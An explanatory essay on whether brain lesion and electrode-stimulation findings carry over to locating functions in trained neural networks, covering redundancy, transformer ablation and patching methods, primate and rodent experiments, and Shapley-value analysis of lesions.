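# Finding where a function sits in a trained neural network: whether lesions and electrodes carry over from brains

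## The argument from brain electrodes and the objection to it

Localising a function means identifying a limited set of parts in a system as responsible for it. Neurologists have done this with brains since the nineteenth century. They first noted what patients could no longer do after damage to one region, and later passed current through a region and watched the effect. Researchers now attempt the same with artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. A network's behaviour comes from a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets by repeated small corrections. Its developers do not write the steps that the trained network carries out, and mostly do not know them. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the network, which means working out those steps from its parts and their connections.

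Researchers disagree about whether experience with brains is any guide to neural networks. Much of the disagreement is about redundancy, where several parts can each support the same function.

### Pope's thought experiment

In *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Quintin Pope (2021) asked readers to imagine that an alien hands over a collection of AI agents whose abilities range from roughly a rat's to roughly a human's. The agents run on something like neural networks, and their maker did not try to make them intelligible. Researchers have a few decades to study them. Each agent is unique and learned from data that no longer exist. Signals run through it in loops. Nobody can copy, pause or re-run an agent. To see inside one, the researchers have to open its hardware and insert electrodes, at most ten per agent. Each electrode is so much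 larger than the circuits around it that it can only read or drive their average activity. Every operation may do permanent damage, and the researchers have only the technology and statistics of the 1960s.

The agents stand for animals, and a current in certain regions of an animal's brain acts as a reward. James Olds and Peter Milner discovered this in rats in 1953, Robert Heath showed similar results in humans in 1963, and according to Pope such stimulation has worked in every vertebrate on which anyone has tried it. Anyone judging by the slow progress with artificial networks would probably have predicted that experimenters would not find such places in the agents, corresponding to the internal reward signal and in much the same position from one agent to the next.

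From this he concludes that brains must be far more interpretable than the artificial networks of his day, or researchers so poorly equipped could not have got so far. He also concludes that capable and highly interpretable designs must be fairly easy to find, since evolution made no effort to keep brains intelligible, and that engineers who aim for such designs ought to do better still. He treats the brain as evidence about what is possible, and he told a sceptical reader in the discussion below the post that he was not claiming the methods of neuroscience will work on existing networks.

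Pope offers four explanations for the gap between brains and networks. Larger or more robust networks may be easier to interpret, because a network with too few neurons has to use the same ones for several concepts. The brain's layout may also be more legible, because its connections are sparse, its regions specialise, and long or widespread computation uses more energy. The brain results may be less impressive than they seem; Pope thinks publication bias and overselling are "likely part of the explanation". Finally, neuroscientists have put in more effort and expected to succeed, whereas he thought many in machine learning had given up in advance. Attitudes have been slow to change. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) still described responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal, alongside a fast-rising number of successes. If the last two explanations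 account for most of the gap, it gives little support to the inference about designs.

Reward may also be an unusually easy function to find in a brain, because an animal learns throughout its life and needs some reward signal inside its head to do so. When a language model is trained, software outside the network normally computes the reward, and the finished network has no obvious need to represent it, though researchers have since tested language models for reward neurons.

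### The objection, and Pope's replies

A commenter on the post disputed the inference from brains to networks. A brain has to keep working after a blow to the head and resist parasites that would take control of its host, so evolution put safety ahead of performance and built in a great deal of redundancy. This redundancy makes functions hard to suppress, and the commenter argued that it is also why an electrode in roughly the right area works at all. Artificial networks don't face these constraints, so training can push them towards the most efficient compression available.

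The commenter compared such a network to the shortest program that performs a given task. Changing anything in it would mean redesigning nearly all of it. A programmer would learn very little from reading the code, and nobody could explain it more briefly, since it is already as compressed as it can be. Human programmers avoid writing like this because they have to maintain their code, though they move in that direction when speed matters most. An automatic optimiser has no such constraint. On this view, brains are poor evidence about "standard, highly optimized neural nets".

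Pope answered that networks do suffer internal damage, and more often than brains do. Many training procedures use dropout, which switches off a random fraction of neurons at every training step, and others add noise to the corrections. He also argued that resistance to parasites should have made brains harder to control, and that having several easily activated reward centres seemed a bad defence. Finally, he denied that brain functions are hard to suppress. Researchers had reversibly disabled conditioned fear in mice, and amnesia and aphasia (the loss of language after brain damage) are also forms of suppression, in a sense.

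His last reply concerned the shortest-program comparison. Training changes every part of a network at once, so each part has to stay compatible with the others as they change. He expected this to favour flexible internal codes that many parts share. His example was the transformer, the design behind most language models, where the components that push the output towards a particular word represent that word with the same code that the network uses for it on input. A network encoded as briefly as possible would be unlikely to do this. The example is weaker for models that use a single table of codes both to read words in and to score them at the output, because that design encourages the match. A shared code makes a part's output easier to read, but it does not show where a function sits or how many copies of it exist.

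The reply about dropout is in tension with Pope's own post, where he calls dropout "actually very bad for interpretability". Ideally, he reasons, each human concept would have one neuron to itself in each layer. But if dropout silences 10 per cent of neurons at random, a network built that way would lose a tenth of its concepts on every input. To keep a concept available at least 99.9 per cent of the time, it needs three neurons for that concept, since 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999. The post therefore presents the extra copies as an obstacle to finding anything, although in the discussion they make networks more like the brains in which electrodes worked.

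Pope proposes a measure called "suppressability" that raises a similar tension. It builds on work in which researchers located neurons associated with a fact, such as the capital of France, and suppressed them. The measure is the average relative fall in the probability of the right answer. Pope suggests using it to compare networks with different architectures, or even training networks to score well on it, though he admits that a network might learn to score well without becoming any easier to understand. Redundancy would lower a network's score, because spare copies could take over when the chosen neurons are suppressed. In the commenter's account, however, redundancy is what let Olds and Milner succeed.

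### Clustered and scattered copies

Both views can be right, because redundancy affects switching a function on differently from switching it off, and its effect depends on where the copies lie. Suppose a function has m copies, each sufficient alone, that lie far apart, and an intervention reaches each copy independently with probability q. A lesion abolishes the function only if it reaches every copy, which has probability q^m. Stimulation drives the function if it reaches at least one, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. For q = 0.1, going from one copy to three lowers the chance of a successful lesion from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent and raises that of successful stimulation from 10 per cent to about 27 per cent.

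If the copies lie side by side, an intervention that reaches one reaches them all, so switching a function off becomes about as easy as switching it on. This kind of redundancy is clustered. A standard example is the cortical column, a narrow patch of cortex in which neighbouring neurons respond to similar things. Redundancy is scattered when the copies are spread through the system.

Clustering also helps when an electrode can't isolate single neurons. If an electrode records the average of N neurons, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ, averaging reduces the noise to σ/√N. If all N neurons carry the same signal s, the average contains all of s, but if only one carries it, the average contains s/N. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore N times higher in the clustered case, so with a hundred neurons, a signal that is obvious when they all carry it can be undetectable when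 only one does. Clustering helps stimulation in a similar way, because a current that drives a hundred neurons with unrelated functions sends a mix of unrelated signals downstream. So the commenter's account of why electrodes work is plausible when the copies are clustered, and the fear experiment in mice is consistent with it if one intervention can reach the whole cluster.

### Four claims that evidence can test

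The dispute mixes several claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

1. Brains allow localisation because they are redundant.
2. Trained networks lack redundancy.
3. Without redundancy, localisation fails.
4. To localise a function is to understand it.

The way brains grow, rather than redundancy, may explain why their functions are localised. Genes lay down most of the long-range wiring before birth, and neurons can later shift their connections only over short distances, which is why the visual cortex is at the back of everyone's head. If this fixed layout explains localisation, redundancy may have had little to do with Olds and Milner's success, and an artificial network with no inherited layout would lack the feature that mattered. Lesion studies are relevant because they show whether damage to one place removes one function and spares the rest.

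The claim that networks lack redundancy is a guess about what training favours. Training rewards good output, and rewards brevity only indirectly, if at all. In learning theory, too, a simple model need not be a short one. *Simple versus Short*, a post on the theory of statistical models, works through an example in which the relevant measure of complexity depends on more than the number of effective parameters. Researchers have in any case measured redundancy directly, by removing or merging parts of networks and recording how much performance falls.

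Whether localisation fails without redundancy depends on the instrument. A function that sits in only one place would be the easiest to find for someone who can read single neurons. The main problem with compression is that it can make different functions share neurons. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Ten thousand neurons used in pairs like this offer almost fifty million combinations. Removing neuron 1 would damage both "cat" and "chair", and stimulating it alone would mean nothing in particular. A network can share neurons like this and still hold several copies of each function, so evidence of redundancy does not rule out the trouble that the commenter expected from compression.

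Pope's argument relies on the claim that locating a function amounts to understanding it, though nobody in the exchange states this. He defines "interpretable" to cover both an abstract understanding of a system's algorithms and the ability to change its internal states with useful, predictable effects. The reward experiments demonstrate that ability but provide little understanding of the algorithms; nobody in 1953 understood the circuit. Another commenter distinguished "ersatz interpretability", which means collecting clues about what a system is doing, from "real interpretability", which means knowing how it does it.

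Clues can be useful. Some game-playing programs compute an explicit estimate of their chance of winning, which their developers can watch to see how the program rates its position. One could get a rough sign that a network is representing blueberries by training a simple classifier on its internal activity, using pictures with and without blueberries, though the classifier would miss cases where the network represents blueberries without any in view. The commenter favoured building such a classifier for every word in the dictionary but doubted that real interpretability could ever be complete, since some of a string theorist's concepts would stay opaque to most people under any method. Pope replied that clues and real interpretability lie on one spectrum, with better explanations capturing more of the factors behind behaviour. A third participant worried about rare cases in which an odd piece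 of wiring produces a bad decision that the usual clues would not reveal. This matters to anyone who wants to rely on a system, because a clue that holds on a thousand ordinary inputs can still fail on an important one. Most of the later brain results in Pope's post are clues of this sort. They include lie detection from brain scans, for which he cites accuracies of around 75 per cent from relatively pessimistic studies and up to 90 per cent from others he does not really believe.

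*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. An electrode that reliably rewards a rat achieves a practical goal with almost no knowledge of mechanism, so it meets half the definition at best. Researchers still disagree about whether knowledge of mechanisms or practical success deserves the effort. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog essay critical of the Google DeepMind interpretability team's turn towards measurable safety tasks, judges understanding and intervention separately, and its author thinks that pursuing intervention tends to crowd out understanding.

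### The parts of a network and the ways to intervene

Most of the evidence about localisation in recent networks comes from transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back to them. This running total is called the residual stream.

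Two kinds of component write to it. An attention head moves information between positions in the text: for each token, it takes a weighted mixture of what other tokens carry. An MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. In the simplest version, neuron i takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a fixed non-linear function f and adds a multiple of its own output vector v_i to the stream. The whole MLP contributes

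MLP(x) = Σ_i f(w_i · x + b_i) v_i,

where the weights w_i and the offset b_i determine what the neuron responds to. After the last layer the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the logit, and converts the scores z into probabilities by p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Experimenters often report the difference between two logits, say for "Paris" and "Rome", because it fixes how many times likelier the one answer is than the other.

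A direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons, or across the numbers in the residual stream, that an experimenter can measure or change as one quantity. The common interventions all replace what a component c puts out on an input x:

| Intervention | Replacement for c(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero |
| Mean ablation | The average of c over many inputs |
| Resample ablation | The value of c on another input, drawn at random |
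| Activation patching | The value of c on another input, chosen for comparison |
| Steering | c(x) + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength |

Ablation, the counterpart of a lesion, replaces a component's output with zero, with its average (mean ablation), or with its value on another input (resampling). These three versions can give different results. A neuron whose output stays near 5 on every input carries almost no information, yet setting it to zero may disrupt the later layers simply because they never received a zero from it in training. Mean ablation avoids most of that disruption. Resampling uses only values that really occur, but it feeds in information about the wrong input.

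In a typical patching experiment, the researcher runs the network on a question about the capital of France, stores one component's value, and inserts it while the network processes the same question about Italy. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component carries information about the country. Steering is the method most like stimulating a brain with an electrode, because it adds activity that the input did not produce.

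Reverse-engineering a network takes more than any one of these interventions. Sharkey and colleagues say the usual steps are decomposing the system into parts, describing what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing the description. If the test fails, the researcher goes back and improves the decomposition or the hypotheses. They contrast this with starting from a concept and looking for the components that match it, which is closer to what Pope's imagined researchers do when they search for a reward site. The first step is already difficult, because networks do not divide naturally into the units of their architecture. A single neuron or attention head often responds to several unrelated things.

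The electrode comparison also assumes that each part has a location. The order of the neurons doesn't affect the sum in the MLP formula, so shuffling them along with their weights wouldn't change the network's behavior. Neuron 512 is no nearer to neuron 513 than to any other in its layer. Layers do have an order, and in some image networks a unit's position corresponds to a position in the picture, but nothing in a transformer matches a patch of cortex that one electrode can cover.

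But the researcher escapes nearly every limit in Pope's story. She can copy the network, stop it, run it on the same input a thousand times, and read or set each value exactly, which Sharkey and colleagues describe as impossible in biological systems. This access removes the averaging problem that made clustered copies so useful when working with an electrode, but the search problem remains. Ten thousand neurons contain more than 166 billion sets of three, too many to ablate one by one to find a set that includes every copy of a function. Clustering in a network therefore has to mean something other than nearness in space, such as belonging to the same layer or head, or sharing a direction. If two neurons have nearly the same output vector, removing that direction from the residual stream downstream of both removes both neurons' contributions, whichever layers they are in.

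## What brain stimulation and brain lesions show

Current from an electrode excites whatever cells lie near its tip, whether or not they are related. Olds (1958) estimated in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* that an electrode in a rat's brain fired cells at least half a millimetre away, and a sphere of that radius in the cortex would hold tens of thousands of neurons. Yet some of the rats pressed a pedal thousands of times an hour to get more stimulation, a more specific effect than one would expect from driving unrelated neurons all at once. Later experiments in other regions give a fairly good idea of when such crude stimulation has a specific effect.

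### The reward experiments

Olds made the discovery by accident, as Thompson (1999) recounts in *James Olds*. He came to McGill University in 1953 to study the reticular system, a midbrain region involved in sleep. In one rat, the electrode missed and landed in a nerve pathway from the rhinencephalon, a group of forebrain structures. Olds shocked the rat whenever it entered one corner of a box, and it kept returning to that corner. By the second day, he could steer it almost anywhere with a small shock for each step in the right direction. After a day without food, the rat stopped where it received the current in a T-shaped maze and never went on to the mash at the end.

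Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, taught Olds how to implant and use electrodes. Olds and Milner published the result in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). The septal area, near the front of the brain, then seemed to be the most rewarding place to stimulate.

Olds then let the rats stimulate themselves. Each step on a pedal delivered at most half a second of current. Without current, a rat pressed about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay under the only opening it could look out of, and about five times an hour after that. Current at a rewarding site raised the rate to 200 or more an hour, and the best sites produced 5,000 to 7,000. With the electrode at a punishing site, the rat pressed two or three times in the whole experiment. Rats also learned mazes to reach the current and eventually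 ran as fast as hungry rats run for food, so a mere compulsion to press is an unlikely explanation.

Hitting a rewarding site took little skill. When Olds placed 76 electrodes at roughly random points in the midbrain and forebrain, rats sought the current at 36 of them, avoided it at 11 and were indifferent at the other 29. If Pope's imagined researchers placed ten electrodes independently in agents built like rats, all ten would miss only about once in 600 attempts. The abundance of rewarding sites largely explains how experimenters succeeded with the equipment of the 1950s.

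It is less clear that the 36 sites were redundant copies. Olds's later mapping found that the most reliably rewarding sites were in the lateral hypothalamus and the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres running through it. Stimulating one tract at several points will reveal several rewarding sites even if there is only one reward system. The sites also differed in whether the animal got enough, which interchangeable copies of one function should not do. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times in a single daily hour, but only 1,000 times in a full 24 hours.

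The most useful evidence about clustering is how the rate of pressing changed with the current. Olds raised the current from 0 to 150 microamperes in steps of ten and assumed that all the cells had similar thresholds, so that each step recruited a wider ring of cells around the tip. In some places the rate kept climbing, as it would if each new ring contained reward cells. In the middle hypothalamus, where punishing areas are mixed in with rewarding ones, the rate rose, dipped and rose again. In part of the septal area it jumped to its full value at the threshold and stayed flat up to fifteen times that current, which suggests a thin band of reward cells surrounded by tissue that had no effect on the rate. An electrode can therefore work without a pure cluster, as long as the other cells it excites don't push behaviour in another direction.

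Olds and two colleagues later used much finer electrodes and found places in the hypothalamus where current produced only drinking, only eating or only self-stimulation. Current in other places still produced a mixture, so Thompson calls the reward system "partially separable" from the rest.

### Direction columns in visual area MT

Visual cortex allows a stricter test, because the experimenter can record what the cells at the electrode's tip respond to before stimulating them. Most neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), which processes visual motion, have a preferred direction, meaning they fire most strongly when something moves that way. Neurons with the same preferred direction lie together in columns perpendicular to the surface of the cortex. In 1990 William Newsome and his colleagues reported that a weak current in one of these columns shifts a monkey's judgement of motion towards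 the column's preferred direction.

In these experiments the monkey watches a patch of moving dots for one second. A fraction of the dots, called the coherence, moves together in the column's preferred direction or the opposite one, while the rest jump about at random. The monkey then looks towards one of two targets to report the direction. Current flows on a random half of the trials. One can describe the choices by

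P(preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bc + ds))),

where c is the coherence, with a minus sign for motion in the opposite direction, and s is 1 on trials with current and 0 otherwise. The ratio d/b then gives the strength of real motion that would have had the same effect as the current.

The size of this effect varied a great deal from site to site, and DeAngelis and Newsome (2004), in *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, looked for the reason. Most MT neurons also respond to binocular disparity, the slight difference between the two eyes' images that indicates depth. Patches with strong depth tuning lie among patches with weak tuning. The experimenters stimulated 102 sites in three monkeys and measured the depth tuning of each by the index

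DTI = (R_max − R_min) / (R_max − S),

where R_max and R_min are the responses at the best and worst depths and S is the activity with no stimulus. An index near 0 means that depth hardly matters to the site. Depth was irrelevant to the task, and in the main comparison the dots appeared at a depth that drove the site almost as hard as possible.

| Monkey | Sites | Correlation between the effect of current and depth tuning | Coherence needed to judge direction, without current |
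|---|---|---|---|
| S | 38 | −0.69 | 21.5% |
| T | 36 | −0.52 | 22.8% |
| R | 28 | −0.03 | 16.1% |

In monkeys S and T, current almost always shifted judgements at sites with a depth-tuning index below 0.5, but much less often at sites above 0.5. At one site in monkey S with an index of 0.37, the current had the same effect as a change of 38.7 percentage points in coherence. At another, with an index of 0.87, it had no detectable effect. In monkey R, depth tuning made no difference, and current often shifted judgements at strongly tuned sites too.

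Across 571 recordings, sites with strong depth tuning were as selective for direction as the others, and among the stimulated sites they responded as vigorously, so the recordings don't suggest that they carried poorer information about motion. Monkey T also learned to judge depth, and in that task the pattern reversed: current at the depth-tuned sites shifted its judgements, while current elsewhere had little effect. The electrode was evidently driving the cells at the depth-tuned sites, but the monkey's decisions about motion did not depend on those cells.

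DeAngelis and Newsome favour the explanation that the monkeys used different strategies. Columns insensitive to depth respond well to every stimulus used in training, so a monkey can do the task using those columns alone. Monkey R seems to have used both kinds of column, and it needed the least coherence to tell the direction, as expected if it drew on more neurons. The experiment can't rule out that the two kinds of column send their fibres to different places, but then monkey R's brain would have to be wired differently from those of the other two monkeys.

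The effect of the current also depended on the depth of the dots. At one moderately tuned site, current had the same effect as a 17-point change in coherence when the dots appeared at the site's preferred depth. It had no effect when the dots appeared at another depth, and the 17-point effect returned when they went back to the first. Across the 65 sites suitable for this comparison, the effect tended to depend more on dot depth at sites with stronger depth tuning, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.37).

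The experimenters in this study accepted a site only if direction tuning was strong along at least 300 micrometres of the electrode's path and the preferred direction varied by no more than 45 degrees. The effect of current still ranged from very large to nil across the 102 sites, although recordings alone would have suggested that every site contributed to the judgement. When neighbouring neurons prefer similar directions, a current can produce a coherent signal, but that signal changes behaviour only if the rest of the brain is using that column for the task.

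### Places where neighbours disagree

The subthalamic nucleus is a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement, and surgeons stimulate it to treat Parkinson's disease. Branam, Gold and Ding (2024), in *The subthalamic nucleus contributes causally to perceptual decision-making in monkeys*, recorded 203 of its neurons while two monkeys judged moving dots and answered as soon as they were ready. In one group of neurons, activity depended on both the monkey's choice and the strength of the motion. A second group became active soon after the dots appeared, whatever they showed, and then faded. A third tracked the strength of the motion in much the same way for both choices. Each pattern matched what a different earlier theory had predicted for the whole nucleus.

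These groups overlap in space. The researchers gave each neuron a silhouette score, (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to neurons in its own group and b is its average distance to neurons in the nearest other group. Well-separated groups score close to 1. The averages in the two monkeys were −0.09 and −0.11, so a neuron was often closer to members of another group than to members of its own.

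Stimulation had correspondingly mixed effects. Current biased the monkey's choices at 23 of 54 sites, towards the opposite side of space at 15 and towards the same side at 8. At 15 sites it made choices depend less on the strength of the motion, and overall it sped up responses by a few hundredths of a second. Branam and colleagues also fitted a standard model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a bound that triggers the decision. The current measurably affected behaviour in 40 of the 54 sessions. In most sessions it altered more than one quantity in the model, and no combination of changes dominated. The effect was hard to predict because neurons with different roles were mixed together.

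Two differences complicate the comparison with MT. The experimenters usually used 50 microamperes, whereas DeAngelis and Newsome used 20, and a stronger current reaches more cells. The subthalamic nucleus also sends diffuse excitation to the output structures of the basal ganglia, which might blur the effect of stimulating even a well-sorted group of neurons.

Some neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, which handles the appearance of objects, respond selectively to glossy surfaces. They cluster weakly, within an area two or three millimetres across. Baba, Nishio and Komatsu (2021), in *Relationship Between the Activities of Gloss-Selective Neurons in the Macaque Inferior Temporal*, found only 16 gloss-selective recordings among 270 in two monkeys. They then stimulated the region in 53 sessions while the monkeys judged whether an object was glossier than a reference sphere. Stimulation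 significantly shifted the judgement in 11 sessions, towards "glossier" in eight and "less glossy" in three. Chance alone would produce two or three significant shifts in 53 sessions.

Gloss-selective activity and an effect of current in the expected direction coincided at only one location. Elsewhere, current often had no effect where the recordings showed a preference for gloss, or it worked at points slightly further forward. At one site where cells preferred glossy objects, current made objects look less glossy to the monkey, judging by its answers. Baba and colleagues suggest that the current may have acted mainly on nerve fibres, which it excites more readily than cell bodies and which can carry the activity elsewhere. They point out that dense clustering over a wide area, as in MT, would hide such a mismatch, because cells a little way off would have the same preference. If so, part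 of the apparent precision of electrodes in MT comes from this clustering.

Switching off the gloss region was even harder. The researchers injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, 11 times, but the monkeys' sensitivity to gloss fell significantly after only one injection. With 11 tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 43 per cent. However, the timing favours a real effect, because the deficit peaked at 18 hours and was gone by 42, as in earlier work with the drug. Later injections in the same monkey had less effect than the first.

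Human patients, who can describe what they experience, report similarly uneven effects. According to Cicmil and Krug's (2015) review, *Playing the electric light orchestra*, current in the primary visual cortex reliably produces a small spot of light at the position in the visual field that the stimulated point represents. Results in higher visual areas are less regular. When current was applied at one site that responded best to blue-purple, the patient saw that colour. In one study of sites selective for faces, stimulation at two-thirds of them either evoked face-related hallucinations or disrupted the naming of familiar faces. In another, current over a face area produced a simple spot of light or nothing. Cicmil and Krug suggest that higher areas may work with patterns of activity too complex for a single electrode to imitate. Stimulating all the cells in a place together does little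 to reproduce a function that depends on which of them are silent.

### Losing one area or two

Stimulating a brain area can show that activity there produces a behaviour, while removing the area shows whether the behaviour needs it. Neuropsychologists put most trust in a double dissociation, in which damage to one area harms function A and spares B, while damage to another harms B and spares A. This method can miss an area's role when another area can do the same job.

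Rapid eye movements, called saccades, are the standard case. The frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, each connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes, and stimulating either one with electric current makes the eyes jump. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) reviews the effects of destroying them. A monkey that loses one structure has trouble making saccades for a time and then recovers, but losing both causes a lasting deficit. Scattered copies of a function should produce this pattern. A researcher who destroyed one structure at a time and tested the animals months later would conclude that neither mattered much.

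In a later experiment, researchers stimulated the frontal eye field while the superior colliculus was inactivated with lidocaine. If the two routes were independent, the eyes should have moved normally, but in about half the cases they did not move at all, and in the rest they landed with abnormal scatter. In an intact brain, the cortical route therefore seems to depend partly on the colliculus, and it takes over fully only after a period of reorganisation. A language model whose weights stay fixed has no such period, so the backup heads that researchers have found in some models must be ready before the damage.

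Loss of the primary auditory cortex is reputed to badly impair an animal's ability to locate sounds. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) describes an experiment that silenced the primary area and a neighbouring one, the dorsal zone, separately and together. Only silencing both reproduced the deficit that earlier work had attributed to loss of the primary area. Many of the earlier lesions had probably damaged both areas, because they lie so close together.

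The same pattern can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a double lesion is evidence of redundancy only if the damage stayed within the two areas. In an experiment on recognition memory, monkeys that lost either the amygdala or the hippocampus had mild deficits, and monkeys that lost both had severe ones. The natural reading was that each could stand in for the other, but the surgeon had damaged nearby cortex while suctioning out tissue to reach them. Later lesions confined to that cortex produced the memory loss. When experimenters destroyed both the amygdala and the hippocampus with a toxin that spared the cortex and the fibres passing through, memory was unaffected.

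In the Sprague effect, which James Sprague described in cats in 1966, a second lesion restores a function lost after the first. After he removed the visual cortex on one side, a cat no longer responded to objects in the opposite half of its visual field. When he then removed the superior colliculus on the other side, the responses returned. The usual explanation is that the two colliculi inhibit each other. Without support from the cortex, the colliculus on the damaged side could not overcome inhibition from the other colliculus, and it worked again once that one was removed. A rival explanation is that the balance between excitation and inhibition changes gradually. On either account, the remaining tissue could support the responses all along, and the first lesion made the visual cortex look indispensable when it wasn't. Studying one lesion at a time can therefore overstate a region's importance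 as well as understate it.

### Sudden silencing and permanent loss

Experimenters can now use drugs, cooling or light to silence a brain region for minutes or even milliseconds, which gives the brain no time to adapt. This sudden silencing often disrupts behaviour more than removing the tissue does, so it may not settle what the region's function is.

Songbirds show how this can happen. Zebra finches sing with the help of two brain regions, Nif and HVC, and Nif sends signals to HVC. Temporarily silencing Nif disrupts the song, yet birds that have permanently lost Nif sing normally. Otchy and colleagues, whose work Bell and Bultitude summarise, recorded from HVC to find out why. Activity in HVC became abnormal as soon as Nif was silenced, and the song broke down much as it does when HVC is missing. After a permanent lesion of Nif, HVC activity returned to normal over a day or two, and so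 did the song. The song was disrupted because HVC had suddenly lost a steady input it had adjusted to.

Otchy and colleagues called a region permissive if the behaviour fails when the region suddenly stops working, even though it supplies no essential information. A region that does supply such information is instructive. Recovery after a lesion does not show which kind a region was, because another area may have learned an instructive region's job. The evidence also varies with the method. Mice recover a whisker-based skill within about two days of losing the relevant cortex. Mice that lose their auditory cortex can tell tones apart again within hours, but they do not recover in that time if experimenters keep the cortex silent with light instead of removing it.

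*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2023) introduces a three-stage test and applies it to the primary visual cortex of 13 mice trained to detect faint patterns. The experimenters first used light to silence the cortex on a third of the trials, and detection on those trials fell sharply. They then kept it silent throughout each daily session for six days. By the first full day, the mice detected patterns about as well as they had without silencing. When the experimenters went back to silencing the cortex on only a third of the trials, the deficit returned.

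If the cortex had been only permissive, the rest of the brain should have learned to manage without its input, and the third stage should have done little harm. Spontaneous readjustment between sessions is unlikely to explain the results, because the mice did not start each day of continuous silencing badly and then improve. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally rely on this cortex to detect patterns and switch to other circuits when it is unavailable for a whole session. But the silencing light reduced the cortex's activity by about three-quarters, leaving some signal. Mice might have learned to interpret this weak signal during the long sessions, which they could hardly do on scattered trials. Mice that lost the tissue altogether also recovered, though incompletely, so other areas must be responsible for at least part of the recovery.

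These experiments complicate the argument about whether brain functions are hard to suppress. Pope could point out that a function disappears within moments of silencing one area, and the commenter could point out that the same function is present a week after that area is destroyed. We can conclude little from a lesion result unless we know how long after the damage the function was tested.

### Why electrodes work, and why similar neurons cluster

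The objection's first claim was that functions can be localised in brains because brains are redundant. One kind of redundancy, the clustering of similar neurons, explains a good deal of the success of electrodes. Current has its most specific effects in MT, where neighbouring neurons share a preference, and Olds's rats responded erratically where rewarding and punishing areas mix. But clustering is only part of the explanation. MT contains well-ordered columns that contribute nothing to a particular task, and long fibre tracts may largely explain why experimenters find reward sites so easily. The redundancy that protects a behaviour after injury comes mostly from distant areas with different wiring, such as the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, and it makes lesions harder to interpret.

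The commenter also assumed that evolution built in this redundancy to keep brains working after damage. That may explain why a brain has several copies of something, but it doesn't explain well why they sit side by side. A stroke or a blow that destroys one copy in a cluster is likely to destroy the rest, so an animal that mainly faced local damage would do better with its copies far apart. Copies do protect against the death of scattered single neurons, but they do so equally well wherever they are.

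The gain from averaging out noise has a limit, because neighbouring neurons share some of their random variation. If each has noise of variance σ² and any two have a correlation ρ, the variance of the average over N neurons is

σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ],

which never falls below ρσ². With ρ = 0.1, a hundred neurons are worth only about nine independent ones. This benefit, too, is no reason to keep the neurons together, and shared noise is a reason to spread them out.

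Keeping connections short explains the placement more directly. Suppose there are M kinds of neuron in equal numbers, and each neuron must connect to k others of its own kind. If the kinds are clustered, those k neurons lie within a volume just large enough to hold them. If the kinds are evenly mixed, the volume must be M times as large, so the connections reach M^(1/3) times as far. With eight preferred directions, mixing doubles the length. Shorter fibres take up less space, use less energy and carry signals with less delay. The same reasoning favours mixing where neurons of different kinds need to exchange signals, so it can account for both MT and the subthalamic nucleus.

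None of the stimulation or lesion experiments tests these explanations against each other, because the experiments compare places in adult brains and the explanations concern what shaped those brains. Clustering may not be essential, since neurons that prefer differently oriented edges are largely mixed together in the visual cortex of mice and rats but form columns in cats and monkeys, and all four animals see. Artificial networks with a spatial layout allow a more direct test, because their designers can penalize long connections and check whether similar units end up close together. For brains, the wiring explanation fits the placement of similar neurons better than the robustness explanation does. If the wiring explanation is right, the success of electrode stimulation is largely a by-product of short connections.

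## The logic of removing parts, and tests on systems already understood

Lesion experiments on brains can implicate parts that don't perform a function and miss parts that do, and nobody understands a brain completely enough to check the results. These errors are easier to study in systems small enough to work out on paper, and in machines and networks whose workings researchers already know or can establish by other means.

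### Two parts joined by OR or by AND

Suppose a system has two parts, A and B, and an output of 0 or 1. In an OR system the output is 1 if either part is active. In an AND system it is 1 only if both are. Write v(S) for the output when only the parts in the set S are active. Removing A from the intact system then costs

L_A = v(A, B) − v(B),

and removing both parts costs L_AB = v(A, B) − v(∅), where ∅ means that neither is active. The interaction term is the joint loss minus the two single losses, L_AB − L_A − L_B. It is positive when each part can cover for the other.

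A part's Shapley value measures how much of the output it deserves credit for. The idea comes from game theory, where it serves to divide the winnings of a group fairly among its members. Switch the parts on one at a time in a random order, and note how much the output rises as each one comes on. A part's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. With two parts there are only two orders, so

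φ_A = ½[v(A) − v(∅)] + ½[v(A, B) − v(B)].

| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction term | +1 | −1 |
| Shapley value of each part | ½ | ½ |
| Gain from switching on one part when both are off | 1 | 0 |

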